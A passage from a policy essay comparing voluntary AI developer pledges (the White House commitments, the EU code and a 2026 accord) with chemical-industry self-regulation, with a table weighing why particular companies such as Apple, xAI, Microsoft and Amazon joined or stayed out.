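King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear industry, where Joseph Rees had earlier found that self-regulation greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Fewer companies were involved, regulation limited competition between them, and the government's nuclear regulator backed the programme. The industry body twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

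The chemical industry later replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, an industry representative said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his work with Lenox for helping to improve the industry's programme. He finds that effective programmes tend to be backed by pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, often use third parties to check compliance, and give members a forum for revising the rules.

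### Pledges as clubs, and what carries over to AI

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash describe voluntary programmes as clubs. Members do more than the law requires, and in return they get a benefit outsiders can't have, usually the right to use the club's good name. That name is valuable only if the club can stop members from using it while ignoring the rules. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. Certified American facilities complied better with air-pollution law than uncertified ones, so voluntary programmes can work when members are audited.

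By these standards the White House commitments were a weak club. Like the early version of Responsible Care, they had broad goals, no outside checks and no expulsions. The 2026 accord adds two features King recommends, external auditors and regular meetings on standards. But the auditors report to each company's board, so customers and rivals may not learn which companies have failed. The EU code is the strongest of the three because it offers members a real benefit and is backed by a regulator.

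The findings on who joined Responsible Care apply only partly to the White House commitments. The first signatories were mostly large, well-known companies focused on AI, much like the firms that joined Responsible Care. But the chemical programme attracted the worse performers in each line of business, while signatories of the White House commitments tend to score higher than absentees on transparency and safety. This may be because the administration chose which developers to approach, and because the AI indexes mostly measure what companies document, not how much harm they cause. Nobody can yet repeat King and Lenox's test for AI, because there is no equivalent of the emissions data.

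King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped to clean up non-members by drawing attention to them. The White House commitments may have a similar effect. Reporters have asked why xAI never signed, and such attention may put more pressure on companies that stay out than the commitments put on those that signed.

### Which incentives fit which companies

The table gives a judgment on whether each incentive helps explain what a company did. For a company that didn't join, a reason to join counts as a "yes" if it was weak enough to explain why the company stayed out.

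| Incentive | Apple, absent in 2023, signed in 2024 | xAI, never signed | Developers in allied countries, mostly absent | Microsoft and Amazon, absent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation before a launch | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Influence over later rules | No | No | Yes | No |
| Heading off regulation | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| Access to government | Possibly | No | Yes | Yes |
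| Low cost | Yes | Partly | No | Possibly |
| Legal exposure | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| Disclosure | No | No | No | No |
| Loss of flexibility | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Politics | No | Possibly | No | Unlikely |
| Others' restraint | Possibly | No | No | Possibly |

The best explanation for Apple's signature is that signing required little of it. On the literal reading of the September scope clause, Apple took on no duties for the models it was about to launch. A wish to improve its reputation would fit the timing but not Apple's silence about the pledge, since a company hoping to reassure customers would normally tell them about it. If reputation was a motive, Apple more likely had officials in mind. It could not have influenced the text, which was already ten months old. The reasons to stay out do little to explain why Apple signed in 2024 and not in 2023, because most of them applied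 at least as strongly in 2024, when it had a product to launch.

xAI is the worst fit for almost every incentive. It was about to launch Grok 1 in autumn 2023, when a signature might have helped a newcomer. Signing might have cost xAI more than Apple, but legal exposure and disclosure can't easily explain its absence, because it accepted similar promises at Seoul. Heading off regulation may have mattered less to Musk, who was calling for more of it. Politics remains possible but has no direct evidence behind it.

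Disclosure does help explain why xAI later refused two chapters of the EU code. But a company can respond to different incentives in different pledges, so xAI's reasons in 2025 are weak evidence of its reasons in 2023.

The rewards of signing were mostly in Washington, where developers such as Mistral and Naver had less at stake. The burden of the promises doesn't explain their absence well, because most of these developers signed at Seoul. Germany's Aleph Alpha didn't sign at Seoul but later signed the EU code in full, as did Writer, one of the American companies missing from the White House list. Both signed when there was an open form and a law behind it, which suggests that in 2023 they were willing to make promises but lacked an invitation or a good enough reason.

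Politics is a much better explanation for the Chinese developers' absence. However, avoiding Washington can't explain why they are also all missing from the EU list, which they could have applied to join without an invitation. They may have preferred to deal with the AI Act in their own way, but unlike Meta and xAI, none seems to have explained its choice.

Microsoft and Amazon had the least need to join the 2026 accord to gain access to the administration. Both had signed memorandums on Trump's Genesis Mission. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that White House officials had also gone over an unpublished AI evaluation framework with Microsoft and other companies in August. Concern about disclosure is a poor explanation for their absence because the accord does not require companies to publish anything. Concern about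 legal exposure is not a much better one, since both had signed the whole EU code, which is backed by a regulator.

The remaining explanations are flexibility and free riding. The accord called for an external auditor and a board committee, and a company might reasonably want to see the standards before agreeing to them. Microsoft and Amazon would also share any political benefit from the accord without having to hire an auditor or set up a committee. Both explanations are plausible. A company that was waiting for details could join once the signatories have agreed on standards, but a free rider would have no more reason to join then than it had in September.
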